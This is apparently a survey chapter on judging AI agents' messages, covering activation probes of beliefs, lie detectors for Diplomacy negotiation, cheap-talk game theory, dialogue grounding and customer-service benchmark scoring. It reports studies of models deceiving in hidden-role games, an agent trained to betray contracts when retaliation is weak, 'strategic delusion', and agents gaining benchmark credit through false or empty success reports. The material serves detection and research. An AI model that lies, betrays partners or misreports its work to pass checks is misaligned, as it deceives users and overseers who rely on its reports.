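A high honesty score does not mean that a model is bad at deceiving. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compares the honesty scores of 12 models with how often they won as the impostor in a hidden-role game. GPT-5 scored high on honesty and still won about as often as the average model.

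### Looking for beliefs inside a model

Researchers can also look for beliefs in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Okcu, Wang and colleagues did this with the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026). The model had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal in a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text, which it could see in full at every step. For 3,194 decisions, the researchers compared the move the model made after reasoning with the one it made when forced to answer immediately.

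To estimate the agent's beliefs, they trained probes, small classifiers that use its activations to predict where it is, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. Together the probes give a probability for each possible state s. To estimate what the agent valued, they inferred a score for each state, choosing the scores that best explained its moves.

Let V(s, a) be the score of the state that action a leads to from s, and let E be the average over the states the agent might be in, weighted by the probes' probabilities. The expected regret of the chosen action a is

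Δ = E[max V(s, a′)] − E[V(s, a)]

where the maximum is over all the available actions a′. Regret splits exactly into two parts, Δ = R + I:

R = max E[V(s, a′)] − E[V(s, a)]

I = E[max V(s, a′)] − max E[V(s, a′)]

R is the belief-action gap, the amount by which the chosen action falls short of the best one given the agent's estimated beliefs. I is the value of better information, the amount the agent could gain by learning the true state before choosing. For example, R is large if the agent is sure the key is on its left but goes right, and I is large if it cannot tell which side the key is on.

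| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret, Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of better information, I | 0.214 | 0.314 |

After reasoning, the agent's moves fitted its estimated beliefs better, even though those beliefs had become less precise. On states not seen in training, the probes identified the agent's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after.

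Part of the fall in the gap may come from the measuring method. Okcu and colleagues fitted the values separately before and after reasoning. The values predicted only 29.2% of the moves before reasoning, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four moves, and 45.2% after. Values that predict an agent's moves badly will make those moves look like poor choices, which inflates the gap.

The study is more useful as a warning that a probe can recover a fact from a model's activations even though the model's later computation may never use it. In three cases, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked.

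The researchers also tried to change the model's choices. They could predict how decided the model was from its activations over the last few words of reasoning, but pushing those activations towards a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push. When they instead added a sentence to the written reasoning endorsing the model's second choice, the model switched every time if it had been less than 70% sure, and in 62.5% of cases if it had been at least 95% sure. The researchers caution that the failed pushes show only that these particular edits did not control the model's choice, and that the model may still use the information.

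Evans and colleagues suggest that a system's beliefs should predict what it does when it acts competently, and should correspond to the computations that cause its behaviour. A fact that the system stores but never uses meets neither requirement. So if a probe found "the refund failed" in the activations of an agent announcing a refund, that would not prove that the agent lied, because the agent might not be using that information.

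### Proxies for belief

The main objection to judging messages by belief is that nobody observes beliefs directly. The usual reply is that researchers can infer beliefs from proxies, as courts do when deciding what a defendant knew.

One proxy for a model's belief is the answer it gives when it has no reason to lie. After GPT-4o responded under pressure, Ren and colleagues asked it, outside its assigned role, whether it had lied. Its answers matched the benchmark's label in 83.6% of the cases labeled clearly honest or dishonest. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) describes a detector that reads five neutral answers and the pressured statement. On three kinds of test item, its AUROC was between 0.946 and 0.993. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random lie above a random honest statement, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Telling the detector the model's belief raised the AUROC by at most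 0.006.

The benchmark defines belief by neutral answers, so this agreement shows mainly that the procedure gives consistent results. A model that told the same lie in every neutral conversation would still pass as sincere.

Many of the detector's remaining errors concerned what counts as an assertion, not what the model believed. In one set of tests, 11 of its 13 false alarms came from items in which the model had continued a user's draft containing a false claim, such as that George Washington Carver is best known for inventing peanut butter. The detector counted continuing the draft as asserting the claim, but the benchmark did not. It is also unclear whether this is assertion under Chisholm and Feehan's definition, since a ghostwriter may not be inviting anyone to trust the ghostwriter's own word.

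The other proxy for belief is the evidence available to the agent. In 274 of the benchmark's 1,000 public items, the model's private instructions contain the relevant fact, and the test counts the model as believing it. For a message about a refund, the evidence can be a refusal from the payment tool. Researchers who check an agent's claims against its own transcript also rely on this kind of evidence. But an agent can overlook a line in a long transcript, so the refusal proves only that the agent should have known.

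Evans and colleagues propose a standard against "negligent falsehoods," statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that the system could feasibly have recognised as such. The standard does not depend on what the system believed, and it also covers an agent that announces a refund without checking.

### When the verdicts differ

Evans and colleagues imagine a company spokesperson who sincerely tells the public something that other staff know to be false. The same could happen at a support desk with two agents. The payment agent receives a refusal but passes on the message "done," and the writing agent tells the customer that the refund has been processed. The writing agent was honest if we judge it by what it believed, but its message was false according to the database.

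The customer needs to know whether the message matches the database, because that settles whether the company still owes the money. The engineer who has to prevent a repeat needs to know whether the speaker believed the message, because the answer points to the payment agent as the source of the problem. When the tool returns an error but the refund goes through, the customer has nothing to complain about, but the engineer still has a problem, because an agent that announces refunds it thinks have failed will usually be wrong.

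Evans and colleagues prefer a standard of truthfulness for public rules, although they think certifying honesty could form part of it. One reason is that under an honesty standard, a company could escape blame by having a sincere but misinformed system speak for it. Another is what they call strategic delusion. If training rewards a system both for honesty and for a profitable falsehood, the system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. An agent that sincerely believed every refund had gone through would then pass an honesty test even if customers had not received their money.

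## Judging messages by what the speaker stands to gain

When Germany promises to move to Sweden, England has to write its own orders before it sees Germany's, so it learns too late whether Germany kept its word. England also cannot see what Germany believes or intends, but it can look at the board and work out what Germany would gain by lying.

Negotiation in Diplomacy is what economists call cheap talk, because the messages cost nothing to send and bind nobody. How far such a message should change a hearer's mind depends on how much more likely the speaker is to send it when it is true than when it is false. By Bayes' rule,

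odds after the message = odds before × P(sent if true) / P(sent if false)

Suppose 80% of a company's refunds go through, and the company rewards its support agent for closing complaints. If the agent announces a refund every time, the message is equally likely whether or not the refund went through, so a customer who reads "your refund has been processed" should still put the chance at 80%. If the agent admitted half of the failures, the customer could raise that estimate to 89%.

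Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that talk can be informative "even if players ruthlessly lie when it suits them." A misinformed hearer tends to make mistakes, and if those mistakes also hurt the speaker, the speaker has a reason to tell the truth. The hearer then needs a good idea of the speaker's interests but not of the speaker's character.

### Signals between partners

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described signalling games in which the sender and receiver want exactly the same thing. The sender sees the state of the world and chooses a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has one correct act, which both players want the receiver to choose.

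Suppose a payment program can send a 0 or a 1 to a program that manages refund tickets. The refund has either gone through or failed, and the ticket program can either close the ticket or retry the refund. If the payment program sends 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the ticket program closes on 1 and retries on 0, neither would do better by changing its rule alone. Game theorists call such a pair of rules an equilibrium. The reverse code works just as well, so the link between the signal and the refund's status is a convention that lasts because it serves both programs.

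Shared interests do not guarantee a useful code, though. In another equilibrium, the payment program always sends 1, and the ticket program ignores the message and does whatever is usually right. Farrell and Rabin call this kind of outcome "babbling" and note that it is possible in every cheap-talk game. They find it absurd between people who share a language and have no reason to lie. In their view, people start from the literal meaning of a message and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

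### A speaker who exaggerates

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens when the interests of speaker and hearer only partly overlap. Wolitzky (2024) presents a simple version of their model in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course notes.

Imagine an agent that reports how much of a job it has finished. The true share θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and only the agent knows it. The customer then chooses what share a of the fee to pay. The customer wants to pay exactly θ, and the agent wants slightly more, θ + b. Their payoffs are

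customer: −(θ − a)²

agent: −(θ + b − a)²

Suppose the bias b is 1/20, so the agent would like 5 percentage points more than it has earned. If the customer believed every figure, the agent would add 5 points. If the customer subtracted 5 points to correct for this, the agent would add 10. Each correction would lead the agent to add more, so the customer can't rely on exact figures.

Vague reports can survive, because the smallest available lie may then be too large to be worth telling. Suppose the agent reveals only which of several intervals θ lies in, with boundaries t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to 1. The customer pays the midpoint of the reported interval. An agent exactly on the boundary tₙ must be indifferent between the messages for the intervals on either side, since otherwise agents close to the boundary would send the wrong one. Its preferred payment, tₙ + b, must therefore lie halfway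 between the two midpoints:

tₙ + b = ½ × [(tₙ₋₁ + tₙ)/2 + (tₙ + tₙ₊₁)/2]

This rearranges to

tₙ₊₁ − tₙ = (tₙ − tₙ₋₁) + 4b

so each interval is 4b, or 1/5, longer than the one below it. With three intervals, the lowest of length x,

x + (x + 1/5) + (x + 2/5) = 1

which gives x = 2/15. The cut-offs are 2/15 and 2/15 + 5/15 = 7/15. Four intervals would require 4x + 6/5 = 1, which makes x negative, so at most three distinct messages are possible.

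| Share of the job finished | What the message amounts to | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2/15 | "Barely started" | 1/15 |
| 2/15 to 7/15 | "Less than half done" | 3/10 |
| 7/15 to 1 | "About half done, or more" | 11/15 |

An agent that has finished 10% of the job would like to be paid 15%. The true message gets it about 7%, which is closer to 15% than the 30% it would get from the next message up, so it tells the truth. The message that claims the most progress is the vaguest, covering more than half of the range. Even so, the three messages cut the customer's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.016.

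In general, N messages are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) < 1. When b is 1/4 or more, even two messages are impossible, and the customer learns nothing. Sobel and Crawford proved that equilibria take this interval form for a much wider class of payoffs. They also showed, under further assumptions, that the hearer does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.

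A hearer has to ask what the speaker would gain from each particular claim, because a speaker with a strong motive can still be credible on some points. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who only wants to make a sale. The value of each good to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and so is the value of buying nothing. If the seller says nothing, the buyer buys with probability 1/2. If the seller says which good is better, the probability rises to 2/3. The buyer can believe this comparison because the seller gains nothing by naming the wrong good, whereas "you should buy something" would be worthless from the same seller.

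### Promises the speaker would want to keep

A promise is about something the speaker still controls, and being believed can change what the speaker wants to do. Farrell and Rabin therefore apply two tests. A statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants the hearer to believe it when, and only when, it is true. A promise is self-committing if a speaker who expects to be believed wants to keep it.

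When two people want to eat together and one says "I'm off to Eatery 2," the statement passes both tests. A promise to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma fails both. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two partners, Susan and Roberto, each choose high or low effort. Each gets 7 if both work hard and 6 if neither does. If only one works hard, that partner gets 5 and the other gets 8. Susan wants Roberto to work hard whether or not she plans to, and she is better off slacking whatever he does.

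The disputed case is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together. Each cell below gives Artemis's payoff and then Calliope's.

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Artemis tells Calliope that she will hunt stag. If she expects Calliope to believe her and hunt stag too, the message is self-committing, because Artemis gets 9 by keeping her word and only 8 by hunting rabbits. But it is not self-signalling, because even if Artemis secretly plans to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt stag, which gives Artemis 8 instead of 7.

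In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), Robert Aumann argued that a player would urge cooperation whatever it planned to do, so an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do." Farrell and Rabin thought the argument had merit but suspected that talk would help anyway.

Germany's promise to England may have the same structure. With English support, moving to Sweden may well be Germany's best option. But if Germany is planning to attack Norway, it also wants England to believe it will move to Sweden, so that England leaves Norway exposed.

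In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) tested Aumann's claim on students in Barcelona, who played for money with a new random partner in each of ten rounds. One student in each pair announced a move by ticking a box. The results were similar across three versions of the stag hunt, one of which used Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten.

| Game | Rounds with a promise to cooperate | Promises kept | Rounds in which both cooperated |
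|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, message before choice | 315 of 330 | 94% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, choice before message | 147 of 180 | 57% | 38% |
| Stag hunt, no messages | – | – | 16% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before choice | 71 of 90 | 10% | 2% |

The first row refutes the prediction that the promise would make no difference. The prisoner's dilemma results show that the students were not simply reluctant to contradict a written form. When everyone knew that the sender had already chosen a move, Aumann's argument fitted the results better, though the share of promises after which sender and receiver both cooperated ranged from 7% in one group to 100% in another.

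Clark, Kay and Sefton (2001), in *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, reached a conclusion closer to Aumann's. As Charness reports their results, players announced cooperation 81% of the time but cooperated only 42% of the time, compared with 19% when they could not communicate. Charness then ran an experiment with the same payoffs in Barcelona, and both players cooperated in 84% of rounds, so the payoffs alone do not explain the difference. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, both players made announcements, which may have made each announcement harder to rely on. The two experiments also used different students. Even in Clark and colleagues' experiment, communication more than doubled cooperation, so the strict version of Aumann's claim looks wrong.

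### Offers that are too good to be true

The lie detector in *Should I Trust You?* turns this reasoning into a calculation. A parser converts a message into a formal representation of its meaning. From this, the detector extracts the proposal, which consists of the move âᵢ that speaker i promises to make and the move âⱼ that i wants hearer j to make. The speaker might instead make the move aᵢ. Without the proposal, the hearer would have made the move aⱼ, which the detector samples from Cicero's model of good play.

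Cicero also has a value function, learned through training, that estimates how well each player will do after a given set of moves. Let uⱼ(x, y) be the hearer's estimated future reward when the speaker plays x and the hearer plays y, and let uᵢ(x, y) be the speaker's. Wongkamjan and colleagues compute three quantities:

Bait = uⱼ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uⱼ(âᵢ, aⱼ)

Switch = uⱼ(âᵢ, âⱼ) − uⱼ(aᵢ, âⱼ)

Edge = uᵢ(aᵢ, âⱼ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, aⱼ)

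Bait is what the hearer gains by going along with an honest offer. Switch is what the hearer loses if the speaker breaks the promise. Edge is what the speaker gains when the hearer goes along with a promise the speaker plans to break.

For example, suppose Germany promises to move to Sweden. It asks England to support the move with its fleet in Norway and to send a second fleet from the North Sea into the English Channel. England would otherwise use that second fleet to help hold Norway. Germany could instead attack Norway with Russian support. The rewards below are invented, and England's are listed first.

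| | Germany moves to Sweden | Germany attacks Norway |
|---|---|---|
| **England accepts** | 30, 25 | 10, 35 |
| **England guards Norway** | 24, 22 | 22, 18 |

The bait is 30 − 24 = 6, so the offer is attractive. The switch is 30 − 10 = 20, so accepting the offer would be ruinous if it is false. The edge is 35 − 18 = 17, so the offer is useful to Germany if it plans a betrayal.

A positive edge means that the offer is not self-signalling, because a Germany that plans to attack still wants England to accept. The three quantities don't measure whether the promise is self-committing, which depends on how Germany's 35 for attacking compares with its 25 for keeping its word. If keeping its word were worth 45, Germany would do better to go to Sweden, but bait, switch and edge would change only if the detector also picked a different alternative move.

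A small neural network uses these three numbers and a numerical encoding of the message's text to predict whether the message is a lie. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested it on 1,000 messages from the earlier games without Cicero, 80 of which the senders had marked as lies. Precision is the share of flagged messages that were lies, and recall is the share of lies that the detector flagged.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
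|---|---|---|
| Value-based detector | 95.0% | 23.8% |
| Same detector, with proposals extracted by people | 96.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked whether the message is deceptive | 9.5% | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, comparing the message with predicted orders | 14.7% | 6.5% |
| Earlier neural network using text and the balance of power | 26.3% | 17.1% |

Llama, a general-purpose language model, called 45.5% of the messages lies when asked directly. Its precision was hardly better than the 8% that random flagging would achieve. Llama received a summary of the board and Cicero's prediction of the speaker's orders along with the messages, although Wongkamjan and colleagues describe it as a language-only baseline. It tended to call a message a lie whenever it differed from the prediction, even though a player usually has many reasonable moves.

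The detector's 95% comes from only 20 flagged messages, 19 of which were lies. The comparison doesn't include a version of the detector without the three values, so it doesn't show how much of the success comes from incentives rather than wording. In a larger collection of games involving people and Cicero, reviewers compared flagged messages with the senders' final orders. They confirmed 72.7% of the detector's flags and 28.2% of those Llama raised when it compared messages with predicted orders.

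High precision is hard because lies about moves are rare. The 286 in the earlier games made up only 1.7% of all messages. A detector that caught all 286 but wrongly flagged 5% of the other messages would raise about three false alarms for every lie it caught.

### Agents that punish betrayal

A speaker's incentives also depend on what happens after a lie. Besides the Simple Deviator, which acted as if it had made no contract, Kramár and colleagues tested the Conditional Deviator, which chose its best move on the assumption that its partner would keep the contract. The Conditional Deviator won two to three times as often as the agents that kept their contracts.

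The researchers tried two defences. Some programs refused to make any further deals with a partner that had broken one. This reduced the deviators' advantage, and in some line-ups reversed it. The stronger defence was retaliation, in which program i answered a betrayal by partner j with moves chosen to maximise

V(i) − αV(j)

where V is a player's estimated chance of winning and α, which the researchers set to 1, is the weight on hurting the partner. When retaliators outnumbered deviators, the Conditional Deviator won much less often than they did.

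Kramár and colleagues then built a program that learned when to betray. It kept every contract until the immediate gain from breaking one was large enough and its opponents were too weak to hit back effectively. They tuned both thresholds for play against six retaliators. The program kept 99.8% of its peace contracts, and 99.7% of its contracts in a version where each contract specified exact moves. In the games with peace contracts, it won 53% of those in which it betrayed a partner. These games lasted about 101 turns, and the betrayal came around turn 82 on average. Overall it won only 1.7% more often than the retaliators.

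This is perhaps the best argument for looking at incentives, because a partner who judged the program by its record would have trusted it most just before it attacked. Asking what the program stood to gain would have given the partner some warning.

Punishment has its own incentive problem, however, because the punisher has to give something up. The researchers found that a population of retaliators was nearly, but not fully, stable, since its members could gain by no longer retaliating or by breaking contracts themselves. Retaliation also requires the two sides to deal with each other again, so a customer who contacts a support desk only once can't retaliate against the agent.

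### Motives without lies

In its first test, the value-based detector raised one false alarm, on a message from Germany to Russia. Germany revealed that Austria had asked for help against Warsaw, promised not to interfere with a Russian move into Galicia, and asked Russia in return to keep its Baltic fleet defending Sweden. Germany kept its promise even though betraying Russia might have brought it a short-term gain, which shows that an incentive to lie is evidence that a message is a lie, but not proof.

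People also keep promises that it would be in their interest to break. In the experiment in *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006), player A could stay out, which gave both players 5 dollars, or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could either take 14 dollars and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. Rolling gave B 10 dollars and gave A 12 dollars unless the die came up 1. A never learned what B had chosen, and the two did not play again. A selfish B would never roll, and a player A who foresaw this would stay out.

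Before A decided, B could send A a written message. Across this version and another in which staying out paid each player 7 dollars, 38 of the 48 players who promised to roll did so (79%), compared with 14 of the 43 who made no promise (33%). If players cared only about their own earnings, nobody in either group would have rolled.

Part of that gap may arise because players who already meant to roll were more willing to promise. But self-selection can't explain why the chance to send messages also raised the overall share who rolled, from 44% to 67% in the first version and from 25% to 49% in the second.

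Charness and Dufwenberg attribute the effect to guilt. Let τ be how likely B thinks A considers it that B will roll, and let γ be B's sensitivity to guilt. Letting A down then costs B the equivalent of 10γτ dollars, so B rolls if

14 − 10γτ < 10

or γτ > 0.4. A promise raises A's expectations and, with them, the guilt of disappointing A. In line with this, players who rolled tended to think that A expected more of them. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, found that changed expectations could not account for the effect of promises in his own experiment, and suggested that people value keeping their word for its own sake. Fear of the experimenter's disapproval is a less likely cause. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a repeat of the original experiment under double-blind conditions, with statistically indistinguishable results.

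Despite these findings, promises are not always reliable. The Barcelona students kept only 7 of their 71 promises to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. They promised by ticking a box, whereas Charness and Dufwenberg's players wrote in their own words. The students also had good reason to expect their partners to defect too. In the games described in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people typically broke their promises to cooperate with language-model agents, though less often when the agent behaved fairly.

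Economists can include a dislike of lying in the speaker's payoffs, as *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* does for Sobel and Crawford's model. The hearer then has to estimate how much the speaker dislikes lying, which is no easier to observe than a belief. In the game Diplomacy, the hearer can at least use a value function to estimate the rest of the payoff. A customer rarely knows what a company rewards its support agent for. And an agent misled by a faulty payment tool will falsely announce a refund without any motive to lie.

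Incentives are more useful for deciding which messages to check. Wongkamjan and colleagues, for example, intend their detector to warn a player to question a suspicious offer before acting on it.

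## Grounding in dialogue systems: what speakers establish together

Checking a message against a record, a belief or a motive assumes that speaker and hearer take the message to mean the same thing. "Your refund has been processed" can mean that the company has approved the refund, that it has sent the money, or that the money has reached the customer's account. If the agent means that the refund was approved and the customer understands that the money has arrived, the message matches the database and the agent is sincere, but the customer may spend money that isn't there yet.

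Many researchers who study dialogue therefore hold that a message succeeds only once speaker and hearer have established that the hearer understood it. The argument is strongest for promises and requests. If Germany never reads England's offer of support, it can't rely on that offer when it writes its orders. If Germany reads the offer but thinks "there" means some other province, the two have no common plan to keep or break. Someone must establish what England promised before using the order sheet to check whether England kept its promise.

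### Presentation and acceptance

In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) analyse a recorded exchange in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car, but stumbles over the last word. Barbara asks "have a car?" and Alan says "yeah" before she answers no. Clark and Brennan argue that Alan had not yet asked his question when he finished the sentence, because Barbara had not understood it.

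They divide each contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, speaker A offers an utterance, assuming that if B responds with evidence e or something stronger, A can believe that B understood. In the acceptance phase, B gives that evidence, assuming that A will then believe that B understood. B can accept an utterance without agreeing with it. Barbara's "no" shows as clearly as a "yes" would have that she understood the question.

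B may not have noticed the utterance, may have noticed it without hearing it correctly, may have heard it correctly without understanding it, or may have understood it. A read receipt in a chat program is evidence only that B noticed the message.

People give evidence of understanding by acknowledging what they hear ("uh huh"), taking a fitting next turn, or continuing to pay attention. If words were the only evidence, every "uh huh" would need its own "uh huh" in reply, and the conversation could not move forward. A fitting answer avoids this because it both shows that the listener understood the question and starts the next contribution.

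How much evidence of understanding people want depends on what they are doing. Clark and Brennan's standard is that both sides believe the hearer has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes." A nod is enough for gossip, but when British telephone operators gave callers a number, the callers repeated it back more than 70% of the time. The two sides can also apply different standards, as when a father keeps testing whether his five-year-old understands the rules of a game after the child is sure he understands them.

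Checking takes effort, and Clark and Brennan argue that people try to keep the total effort of both sides low. Saying something imperfect and letting the other person fix it often takes less effort than planning a perfect sentence. An agent that asks few questions is therefore not always at fault, but before it sends 686 dollars to a card, it has good reason to read back the amount and the card.

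### Slots and values

Engineers who build dialogue systems usually use "grounding" in a different sense, to mean linking a user's words to data. A task-oriented system, such as one that books flights, traditionally represents the user's goal as a list of slots with values, such as "destination: Portland." After each turn, a component called a dialogue state tracker updates the list, and the system searches a database for matching entries. Researchers often score trackers by joint goal accuracy, the share of turns at which every slot is correct. Even a tracker that gets each of six slots right 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets all six right only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). Agents built on language models may not keep such a list, but they still have to supply the same values when they call a booking tool.

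Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021) distinguish static from dynamic grounding in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*. In static grounding, the agent receives a query, looks up the data and delivers an answer, and everyone takes the database to be correct. In dynamic grounding, the agent and user first exchange questions and confirmations until they agree on what the user wants. Chandu and colleagues think research on language technology has mostly assumed the static kind, while using the word "grounding" for any link between text and data.

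Benotti and Blackburn (2021), in *Grounding as a Collaborative Process*, similarly argue that dialogue systems based on deep learning lack collaborative grounding, a key part of which is making mistakes and recovering from them together. This matters in practice because a system can link every slot to the right database entry without confirming that the slots contain what the user meant.

Conversely, an agent can understand a customer perfectly and still fail to find the account. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) examined a machine-translated Japanese version of a customer-service test in which customers wrote their names in Japanese script, but the database still held them in English letters.

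### Booking a flight

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent for a flight from Chicago to Portland on Friday morning. The agent searches the database and offers a flight at 9:10. The customer accepts it and mentions a suitcase. The agent looks up the customer's membership, explains that there is no fee for the suitcase, quotes the fare and asks the customer to confirm. The customer confirms, and the agent then calls the booking tool and tells the customer, "You're booked on the 9:10 to Portland."

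| Step | The agent's record of the goal | Reservation in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Customer makes the request | Chicago to Portland, Friday morning | None |
| Customer chooses a flight | Adds the 9:10 and one suitcase | None |
| Customer approves the fare | Adds "no baggage fee" and "approved" | None |
| Agent calls the booking tool | No change | 9:10 flight, one bag, no fee |
| Agent confirms the booking | No change | No change |

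The booking can go wrong at the first step if the customer means Portland, Maine, and the agent records Portland, Oregon. The agent then finds a real flight to Oregon, books it and truthfully reports a booking to Portland. Comparing the message with the reservation would not reveal the mistake, because both match the agent's incorrect record of what the customer wanted. The agent could have caught the mistake by asking which Portland the customer meant.

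Errors can also arise when the agent reads the database. Suppose the customer's membership doesn't include a free bag, but the agent misreads the record and says the suitcase is free. The customer understands the agent perfectly and accepts the false claim. Reading the details back to the customer won't help, since the customer has no better information. Someone has to compare the agent's statement with the membership record and the baggage policy.

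Finally, the agent's confirmation may not match the reservation. For example, the customer agrees to the 9:10 flight, but the agent enters the 19:10 in the booking tool, or the tool returns an error, and the agent still confirms the 9:10. Comparing the confirmation with the reservation exposes this mistake, but reading the flight back to the customer before booking would not, because nothing goes wrong until the agent calls the tool.

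### Scoring a conversation by its final database

The test that Yano and colleagues translated is tau-bench, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built to measure how well agents handle customer service. A language model plays the customer from written instructions that the agent cannot see. The agent has tools for reading and changing a database, and a policy to follow. There are 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. The score for a conversation is

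r = r(action) × r(output)

where r(action) is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and r(output) is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required piece of text. Otherwise each is 0.

In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can only do the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle, refunded to the right card, and its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64."

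Because the wording of a conversation varies from run to run, Yao and colleagues also measure how consistently an agent succeeds. If it succeeds in c of n trials of a task, the estimated chance that k trials would all succeed is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from c. An agent that succeeds in six of eight trials has a 75% success rate, but its estimated chance of succeeding in four out of four is 15/70, or 21%.

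This scoring would catch the flight to the wrong Portland because the designers wrote down the customer's goal in advance and know which reservation should result, whereas a real airline has no record of what a caller had in mind. It would also catch the missing baggage fee and the 19:10 flight. But it would pass an agent that made the right reservation and then told the customer the wrong departure time, unless the required text included the correct time. Even then, the check only looks for the characters of the correct time, so it would accept a false sentence that contained them.

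Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can get full marks without succeeding. For example, it might process a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which breaks the shop's policy but leaves the database as expected. Some tasks require no change to the database, such as those where the agent should refuse a refund. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes an agent that does nothing and passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks.

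Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, added technical support for mobile phones, where the customer has to act as well. The agent can change the account, but only the simulated customer can turn off airplane mode. The new version allows five kinds of check, and each task uses some of them:

- whether the final database matches the expected one
- whether particular conditions hold at the end, such as the phone having service
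- whether the agent communicated the required information
- whether the conversation fits a written description, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue"
- whether the expected actions took place

The phone tasks use only the second, so an agent that gets the phone working passes even if it gives the customer a false explanation of the fault. Whether anyone could detect a false report of success from the transcript is a separate question.

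The phone tasks give a measure of how much communication matters. Barres and colleagues ran them both with the agent controlling every tool and with the agent guiding the customer, and success was about 20 percentage points lower in the second setup. The agent isn't responsible for the whole drop, since the simulated customer made mistakes in 16% of the phone conversations, and serious ones in 6%.

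Yano and colleagues also found that about 10% of the airline and shop tasks in the original test were invalid. In some, for example, the customer's instructions didn't specify which of several payment cards to use, so the agent could match the expected database only by luck. The original scoring also left out conversations that ended in repeated empty replies. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, scored 93.3% on the airline tasks under that rule and 28.7% when empty replies counted as failures.

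Strong models now do well on these tasks. In Yano and colleagues' corrected Japanese version, Claude Fable 5 succeeded in 90.7% of the airline conversations and 99.4% of the phone conversations. These scores are good evidence that the agent usually understood the request, but they give little information about whether it checked.

### How often models check

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) directly measured how people and a language model check understanding in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. They took 100 human conversations from each of three collections, in which one person supported, taught or tried to persuade another. For each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they had GPT-3.5 write the next message from the conversation so far. GPT-4 then labelled clarifications (asking what the other person meant), follow-ups (asking for more detail) and acknowledgments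 (only signalling understanding) in both the human and the generated messages.

| Share of messages, human / GPT-3.5 | Emotional support | Teaching | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | 27.9% / 10.8% | 12.0% / 11.6% | 8.2% / 1.7% |
| Acknowledgment | 12.9% / 1.1% | 16.6% / 5.7% | 6.1% / 1.8% |
| Clarification | 3.1% / 0% | 3.8% / 0.6% | 0.3% / 0% |

On average, the generated messages were 77.5% less likely to contain one of these acts. Shaikh and colleagues partly attribute this to preference training, in which a model learns to produce answers people rate highly. Their results for emotional support are less clear. After preference training, a Mistral model asked somewhat fewer follow-up questions (16% of messages instead of 20%) but gave more acknowledgments. It also matched humans less closely on when to use each act, although the margins of error were wide.

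Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, compared real chatbot conversations from WildChat and Bing Chat with MultiWOZ, a collection in which a person plays the assistant. They report that language models were three times less likely than humans to ask for or offer clarification. The humans in that comparison were the models' users, who clarified in 6% of turns against the models' 2%. The human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of turns, so the models were not unusual for assistants in this respect. The models differed more clearly from the human assistants in giving much more than the user had asked for, which they did in 45% of turns, compared with 5%. Users corrected the models in 18% of turns and the human assistants in only 3%.

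Misunderstandings also clustered. In WildChat, 12% of users' opening messages showed signs of an earlier failure, such as a rephrased request, but the share rose to 30% for messages that followed another such message. This may mean that one misunderstanding leads to the next, or only that some requests are hard throughout.

### Recognising ambiguity and acting on it

Models often fail to ask for clarification even when they can tell that a question is unclear. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions. Of these, 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", a role that different actresses have played in different films. When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the ambiguous questions, no model requested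 clarification in more than about 5% of cases. The gap is partly due to the design, because the second prompt asked for an answer. Many models also called clear questions ambiguous, so the first figure overstates their ability to recognise ambiguity.

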